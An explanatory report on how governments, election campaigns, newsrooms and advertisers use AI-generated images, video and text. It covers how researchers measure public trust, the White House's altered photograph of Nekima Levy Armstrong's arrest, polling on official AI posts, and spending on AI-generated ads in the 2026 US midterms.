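# Synthetic media used by governments, campaigns, newsrooms and advertisers, and its effect on public trust

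## What is synthetic media, and what would it mean for it to damage trust?

Synthetic media is images, video, audio or text that generative AI has made or materially altered. Generative AI is software that uses patterns from very large collections of existing pictures, recordings and writing to produce new ones, usually in response to a typed request. Governments, election campaigns, news organisations and advertisers now publish such material under their own names. They sometimes use a label or caption to say that AI made it, but often they do not disclose this.

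Most of the concern about synthetic media is about trust. People who keep seeing convincing pictures of things that never happened might stop believing the institutions that publish them, or stop believing pictures in general. It is hard to tell whether this is happening without first defining the terms, because "synthetic" can cover anything from a fabricated image of a riot to a retouched portrait, and "trust" can mean belief in one photograph or confidence in the press as a whole.

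### From full generation to retouching

The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) defines synthetic media broadly as any visual, auditory or mixed content that someone has generated or modified, commonly with AI. The non-profit drew up this voluntary framework with feedback from more than 100 interested parties. It focuses on highly realistic images and sound that the average person could not identify as synthetic, and leaves text aside because it brings different benefits and risks. Text still belongs in a discussion of trust because a resident relies on a written report of a council meeting in much the same way as on a photograph of it.

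"Generated or modified" covers very different things. Fully generated media is made without a camera or microphone, as when a press officer types a description and gets back what looks like a photograph of a street that does not exist. AI alteration changes the substance of a real recording, for example by filling the empty seats at a rally or making a mayor's recorded speech come out in a language she cannot speak. Ordinary retouching, such as brightening a dark frame, does not change the substance, so it does not make a picture synthetic.

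Picture desks can note these differences with standard codes from *Media Topic NewsCodes* (2024), published by the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. There are separate codes for media created with generative AI, media edited with generative AI, human edits with non-generative tools, and automatic sharpening or noise reduction. Generative AI edits include inpainting, where the software fills in a region of the picture, and outpainting, where it extends the scene past the original edge. A phone picture that merges several exposures still counts as a capture from real life.

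These codes mostly classify pictures by the tool used. An editor who uses a generative tool to remove a speck of dust would pick the same code as one who uses it to add a crowd of thousands. Someone who paints a minister out of a photograph by hand would have made only "human edits". European Union law is based more on the effect. Companies that supply generative systems must make their output detectable as artificial, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The European Commission (2026) gave spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing when it announced the guidelines. The effect matters more than the tool for questions of trust, and an alteration is material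 when it changes what a viewer would believe had happened in front of the camera.

### Sorting the uses

Two questions distinguish most institutional uses of synthetic media: whether a viewer who saw the item without a notice could take it for a record of a real event, and whether the publisher disclosed the use of AI in a label, caption, spoken line or policy page. Quiet use is use that the publisher does not disclose. The examples below are imaginary.

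| | Disclosed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Could pass for a record of a real event** | A city council posts lifelike video of a flood running down its high street, with the caption "AI simulation of a severe storm" | A party posts what looks like a photograph of its leader handing out blankets at a shelter she never visited |
| **Could not pass for one** | A newspaper runs a generated drawing of a dragon asleep on a heap of shopping trolleys above a column on inflation, and credits the AI tool | A juice company runs an advert in which oranges row a boat, and does not mention AI |

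The blanket picture is the most worrying of these because it leads voters to believe in a visit that did not take place. The juice advert doesn't mislead viewers about oranges, though some may still resent it when they learn how the company made it, perhaps on behalf of the illustrators it did not hire. That is a different complaint from being misled. The Partnership on AI takes a similar view, asking creators to disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people perceive the content.

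An item belongs in the top row if it looks realistic, even if the people in it don't exist. According to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's lawyers took a similar view of deepfakes in their draft guidelines. A natural-looking picture of a fictitious person would count, while flying humans or elephants driving cars generally would not. One awkward case is a generated model in a clothing advert. The image depicts no particular event, but a shopper may well think a real woman put on the dress.

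The line between disclosed and undisclosed use is also unclear. The Partnership on AI distinguishes direct disclosure, which a viewer can see or hear, from indirect disclosure in the file itself, such as Content Credentials (signed records of a file's origin) or hidden watermarks. For a viewer who does not inspect the file, indirectly disclosed use is effectively undisclosed.

### Trust in an item, in a source, and in everything

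*News media trust and its impact on media use* (Strömbäck and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in news as a relationship in which citizens, in situations of uncertainty, expect to gain rather than lose from dealing with the news media. It also distinguishes between levels of trust. *Going Beyond General Media Trust* (Tsfati, Strömbäck and colleagues, 2022) restates these levels as trust in the news media in general, in types of media such as television, in particular outlets, and in the coverage of particular topics.

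For synthetic media, it helps to add the single item as a level below all of those. Content credibility is how accurate, fair and believable a person finds one picture, clip or article. Source trust is how far that person relies on the institution that published it, such as a newspaper, a ministry or a shampoo brand. General scepticism is doubt about a whole class of material, such as all news photographs, including genuine ones. This scepticism would help a politician who wants to dismiss an authentic recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

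An effect at one of these levels may not appear at another, because people do not apply a single opinion to every level. *Selective Trust in News in the Comparative Context* (Toff, 2022) used a survey of about 93,000 people in 46 media markets and found that 77.4 per cent trusted some of the news brands they rated but not others. About a fifth trusted every brand, and only 2.7 per cent trusted none. Trust can even be lower at one level and higher at another. *Polarization and partisanship* (Suiter and Fletcher) found across 35 countries that people on the political left and right had slightly less trust than others in the news media in general, but slightly more in the news they consumed.

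A small experiment on AI disclosure shows the same difference between trust in an article and trust in its publisher. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short AI-assisted news articles from fictional outlets, with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and analysed the answers of 34 of them. Lifestyle articles scored 9.9 out of 15 for trust with no disclosure and 9.2 with the detailed one, while trust in the outlets barely changed, at 9.91 and 9.89. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the pattern makes sense, because readers can trust an article less for how it was made without thinking less of a publisher that was open about it. When a publisher doesn't disclose its use of AI, the reverse may happen, with readers fully believing a picture at first and losing trust in the publisher later if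 they find out.

### When a fall in trust is harm

A fall in trust is a loss only if the source deserved that trust. Researchers who study how people interact with technology use the term trust calibration for how well trust matches what a system can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues, as is typical in this field, that people who trust a system too much may misuse it and people who trust it too little may not use it at all, so designers should try to calibrate trust instead of always trying to increase it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) applies the same standard to generative AI and treats disclosure as one way to inform people's trust. For a publisher, calibration is how closely people's trust matches the actual reliability of the item or the institution.

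*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) argues that people should trust the media where they have solid reasons to, and should neither mistrust journalists without looking at their work nor trust them whatever they do. Toff has evidence that the trust news outlets receive can differ widely from the trust they deserve. Trust in news in general tends to be higher in countries with a freer press, but trust in individual brands shows no such relationship, and some of the most trusted brands operate where press freedom is low. He argues that falling trust may be a sign of healthy resistance in places where owners or politicians control the press.

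Suppose a health ministry publishes a generated photograph of a finished hospital that hasn't been built. If residents find out and trust the ministry less, their trust becomes better calibrated; the harm occurred earlier, while they believed the photograph. Now suppose a local paper uses AI to tidy the prose of an accurate report and says so, and its readers trust the report less. The report is as reliable as before, so their trust has become less well calibrated. An increase in trust can be harmful in the same way, as when a mark certifying where a photograph came from makes people more likely to believe a false caption underneath it.

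A label helps readers judge material if it lowers their belief in unreliable material more than in reliable material. Altay and Gilardi tested this with headlines. According to Prajod and colleagues' summary, the words "AI-generated" lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, so the label made readers warier but no better at telling the two apart. Researchers can check whether a headline is true, but it is much harder to say how much trust a government or a newspaper deserves, and most studies of trust do not assess this.

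### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is a rating scale. Prajod and colleagues used a shortened form of the News Media Trust questionnaire, in which readers rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that the reporting is fair, unbiased and accurate. Researchers can ask the same questions about an article, an outlet or a country's news media as a whole, which makes trust levels easy to compare. But readers' answers have no consequences for them, and they give those answers under conditions unlike ordinary reading. Participants in this experiment were told to read the disclosure before the article, yet six of the original 40 said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them. Ratings collected this way show how people respond to a label they have read, but are little help in estimating how many would read it on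 a phone.

After each set of articles, the participants also said whether they would subscribe to the outlet, which comes closer to measuring behaviour. Half said they would when there was no disclosure, compared with 44 per cent after one-line disclosures and 28 per cent after detailed ones. In interviews, they mentioned trust or the lack of it more than anything else when explaining these choices, which suggests that their answers do reflect trust in the source. However, no one actually paid for a subscription, and three people said they never subscribe to online news. Willingness to share an item is another common measure, but it is less closely tied to trust because people also share things because they are funny or infuriating. In an earlier experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe, an AI label made both political and non-political news seem less credible but reduced willingness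 to share only for political news.

Source checking was the most ambiguous measure. Participants could spend a token to see where an article's material came from, which the researchers had intended as a sign of doubt. Spending rose from 0.31 tokens per article with no disclosure to 0.42 with one line and 0.46 with the detailed text. But 22 people said they had spent a token out of interest or curiosity about the topic, 19 mentioned trust, and eight had spent one simply because they had reached the last article. A reader would conclude from the token counts alone that a one-line disclosure damages trust, but from the ratings alone that it does not, since they were slightly higher with one line than with none. *Exploring Possible Explanations for the Modest Relationship Between News Media Trust* (2026) starts from a similar mismatch, the consistent finding that trust in news and use of news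 are only modestly correlated.

National surveys have large samples, and pollsters who repeat the same question can follow a country for years. The Reuters Institute asks people whether they can trust "most news most of the time". But it is still somewhat unclear what respondents are answering, according to *What do media audiences mean when they talk about media trust* (2025). Tsfati, Stromback and colleagues point out in *What News Outlets do People Have in Mind* that earlier studies of which outlets respondents picture, mostly American, had inconsistent results. In one American experiment that Toff discusses, a general question seemed to bring less trusted sources to mind, such as cable news and social media, and trust stayed higher when the question named a particular form of news. A country's score can therefore fall because people are thinking of different outlets. Even a real fall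 would not show that synthetic media had caused it, since elections, scandals and much else happen in the same years.

A randomised experiment can show whether a label causes a change in trust. Researchers show everyone the same content, randomly choose who sees it with a label, and compare the two groups. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the label. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, used this method with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, who saw previews of news articles with or without a label giving the origin of the picture. The label increased both the credibility of the image and trust in the news source, which were measured separately. The smaller experiment by Prajod and colleagues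 gives weaker evidence of cause. Participants were randomly assigned to short or detailed disclosures, but everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change in later sessions.

The disclosure penalty is the amount by which trust falls when the same content is labelled as made using AI. To measure the effect of a generated picture itself, researchers would have to show some people a real photograph and others a synthetic one, with no label on either. An experiment that lasts an hour or less is also badly suited to measuring general scepticism, which would presumably build up over months of seeing such pictures, many of them unlabelled.

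## How do governments use generated images, and how has the public reacted?

Some governments use generated images for routine publicity. Ministries in Singapore and Malaysia, for example, have used them to advertise a budget and to mark International Nurses Day. In the United States, President Donald Trump and the White House more often use them to get attention and ridicule opponents. Many of those pictures are obvious jokes, but in January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of a real arrest without disclosing the change.

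### The Levy Armstrong photograph

In January 2026, Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former head of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. One of its pastors is apparently also a local officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Earlier that month, an ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and protests had spread across the area.

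Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong on Thursday 22 January. That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph on X of Levy Armstrong in handcuffs with a blank expression. About half an hour later the official White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was now weeping. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and said she had been arrested for "orchestrating church riots". The post did not disclose the alteration, according to Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, and had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon. Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture. The digital rights group EFF noted that the altered version also darkened her skin.

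Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, overlaid the two pictures and concluded that someone had manipulated the White House version. He told CBS News that the editor had probably used AI (*White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*). The New York Times made nearly identical pictures by asking two AI systems, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's original, which shows that the edit would have needed little skill. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) suggested that the editor had used Google's tools, although checks for a hidden watermark gave inconsistent results.

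When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office replied with a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director. Dorr had written, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, posted a mocking imitation of people asking the same question. Neither claimed the photograph was genuine, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* treated the response as an admission.

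The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest, which her husband had filmed. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, reported that she did not appear to cry at any point in the video, which lasts more than seven minutes. It also shows a federal agent recording her on a phone. When she asked him not to, he said that the footage was "not going to be on Twitter" and that the agents did not want "to create a false narrative".

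EFF argued that the public might never have known what the arrest looked like if Noem had not already posted the original image. The husband's video would also have contradicted the White House version, but only because he was there and filming. Many arrests have no such witness, so EFF cited the case as a reason to protect people's right to record law enforcement.

The National Press Photographers Association objected within a day. In a statement printed in PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026), it said that alterations that change the substance of a scene "weaken public trust in visual media", especially when they come from official channels. The association's code of ethics forbids altering a photograph in any way that deceives the public. The Society of Professional Journalists asked the administration to take the picture down.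 SPJ (2026) warned that others would republish the image without its context, so it would keep misleading viewers who had never seen the original post.

Levy Armstrong also faced criminal charges, and her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said the White House was prejudicing potential jurors by posting a fictitious picture of her. Most federal courts bar prosecutors from making statements outside court that could prejudice jurors, and the New York Times suggested that her lawyers might use the picture to accuse the administration of breaking that rule. According to Burris in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, the case was still going on in November 2026, when she filed new material disputing the government's account of what she had said in the church.

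### Is it only a meme?

Dorr defended the picture as a meme, a joke that people share and nobody is supposed to take literally. The administration had used this defence before. In September 2025 Trump shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote "medbeds", imaginary beds that cure diseases. Asked what he had meant, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that "he likes to share memes", according to PolitiFact.

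The defence is reasonable for much of what Trump posts. In October 2025 he shared a generated video of himself dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet, which was obviously fake. Farid called the video "tasteless and disturbing" but said it "was not designed to be deceptive". Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame compared edited images of opponents to newspaper cartoons, which also exaggerate and humiliate. In Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*, he added that such images show a lack of decorum when they come from official channels. Someone could accept that criticism without thinking that the images deceive anyone.

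The arrest picture is harder to defend in this way. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) cites Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work. He said that people who spend all their time online would instantly recognise the picture as a meme, but that their grandparents might not, and would ask their families about it because it looked real. Henry saw this as an advantage because confusion and anger help a post spread, so even his sympathetic account depends on some viewers not recognising the picture as a meme.

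David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thought officials were calling the picture a meme to make it seem like their earlier cartoons and so avoid criticism. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought the edit was new because it was subtle, producing a "completely plausible" picture that demeaned the person in it. The caption makes the picture even harder to recognize as a joke, because it names a real woman and announces a real arrest, as a police press release would. The only false part is her face. Many people who replied on X said the picture looked manipulated, but nobody has measured how many of the others believed it.

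The other argument is that official accounts publish evidence as well as jokes, and viewers have to be able to tell which is which. Farid expected people to ask why they should believe the White House's pictures of Venezuelan drug boats if it also posts fake pictures of arrests. Six days after the altered photograph appeared, the Department of Homeland Security posted another defendant's booking photograph on X, with her name and the caption "ARRESTED", according to *USA v. Ahmed Order June 12 2026* (2026), a federal court order from Minnesota. That photograph was real, but someone scrolling past the two government posts, each naming a woman and announcing her arrest, could not have told from the posts that only one of the pictures was genuine.

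This argument holds even if nobody believed the crying picture. People who laughed at it now know that the White House will alter a realistic photograph without saying so, and they would be sensible to trust its next one less. That distrust does harm when people need to believe a genuine government photograph. Michael Spikes, a news literacy researcher at Northwestern University, described this as losing the trust that people should be able to have in government information. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, also worried that policymakers would take the White House's example as permission to share unlabelled synthetic media.

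Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different kinds of images. A government can post cartoons for years without making its photographs less useful as records, as long as people can easily tell the two apart. The record argument is still a prediction. It holds only if people used to treat these accounts as reliable records, and many may have stopped long before January 2026 or never started.

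### Posters in Singapore and Malaysia

People have different complaints when a ministry uses AI for ordinary publicity. Fulcrum's *Rethinking GenAI Visuals in Government Communications*, by Brandon Tan Jun Wen of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, describes several cases. Malaysia's Ministry of Communications used generated posters to promote Madani Malaysia, the government's policy slogan, and the country's science ministry used generated images for International Nurses Day. Singapore's Ministry of Finance advertised its 2024 budget with generated pictures.

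Singaporeans online said the budget pictures looked like creepy scam adverts. Malaysians mocked their government for chasing a technology trend and cutting corners instead of paying an artist. Tan attributes this hostility to the distorted hands and faces in early generated pictures, the use of artists' work as training data without permission or payment, and a feeling that pictures without a human maker are not really art. He also points out that scammers and content farms use a lot of generated pictures, so a ministry that uses them can look like a scammer.

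Viewers could see that AI had made the pictures, so none of these complaints accuses the ministry of misleading anyone. Tan thinks sloppy pictures may still erode a government's credibility, presumably by making it look careless, but his evidence is a selection of online comments, and people who dislike a poster are more likely to comment on it than people who hardly notice it. He advises agencies to use AI for sketches, mock-ups and colouring while illustrators stay in charge and correct the errors. This would deal with the distorted hands and some of the resentment about unpaid artists, but not with the objection to how companies train the software.

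### What the polls measured

American pollsters have asked about official AI posts several times. From 20 to 22 October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 adult citizens three AI videos that Trump had posted on Truth Social, his social network, and asked whether they approved of his posting them. One was the fighter-jet video, another showed former president Barack Obama being arrested and imprisoned, and the third showed an imagined Gaza with a Trump hotel and a golden statue of Trump.

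In *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026), YouGov asked a more general question from 2 to 5 February 2026, about two weeks after the arrest picture. Each of the 2,255 adult citizens surveyed judged a random 20 of 40 possible actions by "a U.S. president", and 1,127 of them judged "posting content about real events that has been altered by AI". The table gives percentages. "Against" means disapproving of the video or finding the action unacceptable, and "for" means approving of the video or finding the action acceptable.

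| | Everyone: against / for | Democrats: against | Republicans: against / for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighter-jet video** | 70 / 19 | 96 | 43 / 42 |
| **Obama arrest video** | 69 / 21 | 95 | 38 / 48 |
| **Gaza video** | 66 / 20 | 93 | 35 / 45 |
| **AI-altered content about real events** | 74 / 10 | 91 | 57 / 19 |

AI-altered content about real events tied for the highest "unacceptable" score among the 40 actions listed, alongside withholding disaster aid for political reasons and banning library books on topics the president opposes. Most Republicans rejected it, although they were divided on the fighter-jet video and more of them approved than disapproved of the other two. This difference would make sense if people tolerate satire but object to altered records. But the February question did not name Trump or include a picture, and it is easier to reject a practice in general than to criticise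 a politician one likes for a particular post. The question also didn't mention disclosure, so the result doesn't show whether a label would have made the altered content acceptable.

It is even harder to tell how much of the disapproval in October was about AI. People most often called the fighter-jet video unpresidential, disturbing, offensive and tacky (Republicans most often called it funny), and they might have said the same of a hand-drawn cartoon on the same subject. But 62 per cent of those polled disapproved in general of online videos made with AI tools, so some may also have objected to the technology.

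From 13 to 15 January 2026, a week before the arrest picture, YouGov also asked 1,122 adult citizens about ten immigration posts by the Department of Homeland Security. The posts included memes and poster art, but YouGov did not identify which, if any, were AI-generated. More people disapproved than approved of every post. The gap was one point for a picture of Uncle Sam and 34 points for a skeleton lifting weights, with a caption about turning ICE funding into mass deportations. Opinion varied far more by party than by post. Among Republicans, approval exceeded disapproval by 20 to 58 points, while among Democrats, disapproval exceeded approval by 64 to 88 points.

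Strong dislike of a picture doesn't necessarily change what people think of the politician who posted it. In April 2026 Trump shared an AI image of himself in white and red robes, with light coming from one hand and the other on a sick man's forehead. Many people called it blasphemous, and he deleted it the next morning, later saying he had thought it showed him as a doctor. In Axios' *Poll* (2026), 87 per cent of Americans reacted negatively to it. Nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked the image, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but about seven in ten still approved of Trump's performance as president. Their approval had fallen by ten points, but it is impossible to say how much the image contributed, since Catholic and other church leaders were also criticising his immigration crackdown and the war in Iran.

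These polls measure whether people like a post or find it acceptable, not whether they believe what the government tells them. Trust in government information mostly follows party control of the White House. In September 2026, AP-NORC (2026) reported that 44 per cent of American adults had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies. Since 2024, the share had fallen from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats and risen from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans. If the administration's AI posts have damaged trust among Republicans, the effect is too small to see behind that 23-point rise. Among Democrats, a change of president is enough on its own to explain a large fall.

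### Experiments on government messages

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effect of party, but the closest existing experiments test health and policy messages, not official photographs. Most claims about how pictures like the altered arrest photograph affect trust in government therefore rest on expert opinion and single cases.

AI-generated adverts can work at least as well as those health agencies already publish. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* used a randomised trial to compare official health agencies' existing adverts with anti-vaping adverts made using AI and the help of young people. Young viewers rated the AI adverts slightly higher on four of five measures of how effective they seemed. Labels giving an advert's source made no significant difference, even among the 462 participants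 (three quarters of the total) who passed a check on whether the labelling had worked.

An earlier experiment on vaccination messages was less encouraging for agencies that disclose their use of AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises the experiment, in which Karinshak and colleagues compared AI-written messages with real ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. People rated the AI messages higher when they did not know the source of either. Once they knew, they preferred the CDC's messages and trusted the AI-generated information less. Long et al. describe the same pattern in other research on health messages, where people judge identical content differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI wrote it.

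The vaccination result may overstate the penalty for a real agency, because it compares AI with the CDC as if they were rival sources. A health ministry that drafts a leaflet with AI still publishes it under its own name, so readers would see both the ministry's name and the AI label. They might also miss the label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 people read short texts on nutrition and found that naming AI as the source did not change how trustworthy the texts seemed. But only 41.5 per cent of the people given that information noticed it, so the average result is weak evidence of how readers react when they do see the label.

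For governments, it also matters whether labeling a message as AI-generated weakens support for the policy it explains. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment. The label made content seem less accurate and reduced people's interest in the policy, but it left their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation largely unchanged. The researchers concluded that labels could make people doubt accurate information without making policy messages much less persuasive. An agency that mainly wants to win support could probably label its posts without losing much of it. Labeling is riskier for an agency that needs people to believe a particular fact, such as the date of an evacuation.

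There is even less research on generated presenters, who read out official messages on video. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* tested whether viewers would rate a tobacco policy video differently if they knew that its speaker was AI-generated. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier experiment had used both ratings and written comments to study how people's views of a generated speaker affect the message.

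Long-term effects on trust in government are the hardest to test, because that trust depends on many separate dealings with public agencies. For *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), researchers had an AI model rewrite the messages and replies in 20 real exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where residents write to officials. Each of 220 citizens then judged six exchanges. They were asked the narrower question of how much each reply contributed to trust, since a single reply was unlikely to change anyone's overall opinion of the government. A similar experiment with photographs could test how much one altered picture lowers belief in the next genuine one from the same ministry.

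## How do election campaigns use generated ads, and do voters punish them?

American election campaigns hardly used generated ads in 2024, but they spent about $187 million running them in the 2026 midterm elections for Congress and many state offices. Most of the ads that researchers identified did not disclose their use of AI. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed real opponents giving invented speeches. In polls, voters strongly object to invented speeches, but experiments suggest that they do little to punish campaigns for using AI. Participants who read that a party had used AI to deceive voters did not like the party any less, and AI labels only slightly hurt the candidates who ran the ads.

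### Counting the ads

The most detailed figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It first counted 33 ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It raised the count to 164 in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and to 220 in October.

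To find the ads, the researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and looked for pictures that seemed generated. They paid particular attention to deepfakes, which they define as videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. They added a suspected ad to the list only after confirming that it used AI. AdImpact, which tracks political ads on television, streaming services and websites, estimated the spending figures.

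| Count published in 2026 | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **28 May** | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 48% |
| **4 September** | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| **Mid-October** | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign ads by late October, so generated ads made up between 1 and 2 per cent of that spending. Their share was small, but spending on them had grown very fast from the less than $50,000 Wesleyan found for the 2024 campaigns, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.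 Closer searching may explain some of the increase, because the group described its count as a new line of analysis in May 2026. It can't explain most of it, since 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared only since the start of April.

All the totals are undercounts. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said his team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses, partly because the federal government and many states don't require a disclaimer. The labels that online platforms add don't help much either. For *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had to search Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the data they exported for a keyword search did not include the labels. They found 71 examples.

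The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 to 27 per cent between May and October. Some of the fall probably comes from how Wesleyan found the ads rather than from campaigns becoming less open. In May its staff had only just begun checking ads by eye, so the first list relied more on news reports and on searches for disclaimers, which find only ads that have one. Even 27 per cent may be too high, because the researchers were most likely to miss unobtrusive uses that nobody disclosed. Ads without a disclaimer also cost more on average. In September they made up 69 per cent of the ads and 78 per cent of the spending.

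### Which party ran them?

News reports' estimates of the Republican share range from 80 to 90 per cent, mostly because some counted ads and others counted money. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, put it at about 80 per cent of the messages. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, used the October count to report 81 per cent of the ads and 88 per cent of the spending. Both figures are correct, and the spending share is higher because the average Republican ad had more money behind it.

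The later total of $187 million is harder to reconcile with these figures. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, says 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. If that percentage refers to the number of ads, Wesleyan's list would have had to grow from 220 to about 420 in a month, with every new ad coming from a Republican sponsor. The percentage makes more sense as a share of spending. Republican sponsors accounted for about 95 per cent of the spending added between the September and October counts, and if they also accounted for 95 per cent of the next $50 million, their share of the new total would be 90 per cent.

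Republicans told Axios for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that generated ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Democrats would benefit just as much, yet they paid for only 12 per cent of the ads in the October count, so cost alone can't explain the gap between the parties. Axios also pointed to the White House, whose AI posts set an example for other Republicans. Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, thinks campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react, and that Republican voters are more tolerant of AI because their leaders have promoted it. Still, more Republicans said AI was mostly bad (27 per cent) than mostly good (22 per cent) in a poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

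### From stock footage to invented speeches

The simplest generated ads use AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. A viewer who thinks the handshake is real is hardly more misled than they would be by stock footage of hired actors. Other ads show fantastical scenes that nobody could mistake for real events. One showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and another showed Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator in a packed arena.

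An ad that a Republican super PAC, an outside spending group, ran in Ohio in April 2026 is harder to classify. It targeted Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator who was trying to return to Washington after losing his seat. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes a very lifelike Brown sitting at the end of a birthday party, stabbing at the leftover cake and slipping a noisemaker into his pocket, while the hosts complain that he won't leave. The scene is clearly a sketch, and its message is an opinion about Brown's career that viewers can accept or reject. A campaign could have filmed the same sketch with an actor years ago, but AI made it possible to use Brown's own face.

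Several groups made deepfakes of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One from the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed him reciting social media posts he had written years earlier. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, it was labeled "AI-generated" in the lower right-hand corner, in type that was easy to miss. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six generated ads mocking him within several days. In one that PolitiFact described, he appears to announce that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him.

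Talarico's Republican opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends up drawing himself in crayon, wearing a crown, on top of an open Bible. A notice that some of the video was AI-generated appears only after 20 seconds. Dale Leal reported that the ad quoted Talarico's real remarks, while Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated. Both could be partly right, because the campaign could have taken ideas and phrases from real remarks and still invented the speech. Talarico said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

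A campaign that uses an opponent's real words could argue that it is only dramatising the record. This argument is strongest for the Senate committee's ad, since Talarico did write the posts. But that ad is also easier to mistake for a real recording than Paxton's ad, because a man reading his old posts aloud is plausible. A voter who missed the small type would think Talarico had recently chosen to repeat these statements on camera. That belief is false even if every word is his, and it matters to anyone wondering whether he still holds the same opinions.

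### Indonesia and India

Parties elsewhere have used generated video to promote themselves. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, the country's longtime dictator, who died in 2008, introduces himself and endorses the party's candidates (NPR, 2024). Viewers who knew he was dead were unlikely to believe he had recorded the message, so the video is less misleading than a fake speech by a living opponent. But it still used his reputation to support candidates he never had a chance to judge.

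In India, which voted in the spring of 2024, a trader in Jaipur told NPR that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes. Voters can punish a party for a meme only if they know who made it, and a forwarded meme may not identify its maker. American television ads have to name their sponsors, so researchers can at least ask whether viewers hold the sponsors responsible.

### Voters object, but do they like the party less?

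Voters say they object to AI imitations of candidates. In an October 2026 survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which Greenwood reported, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 per cent rejected using AI to imitate the voice of a campaign's own candidate.

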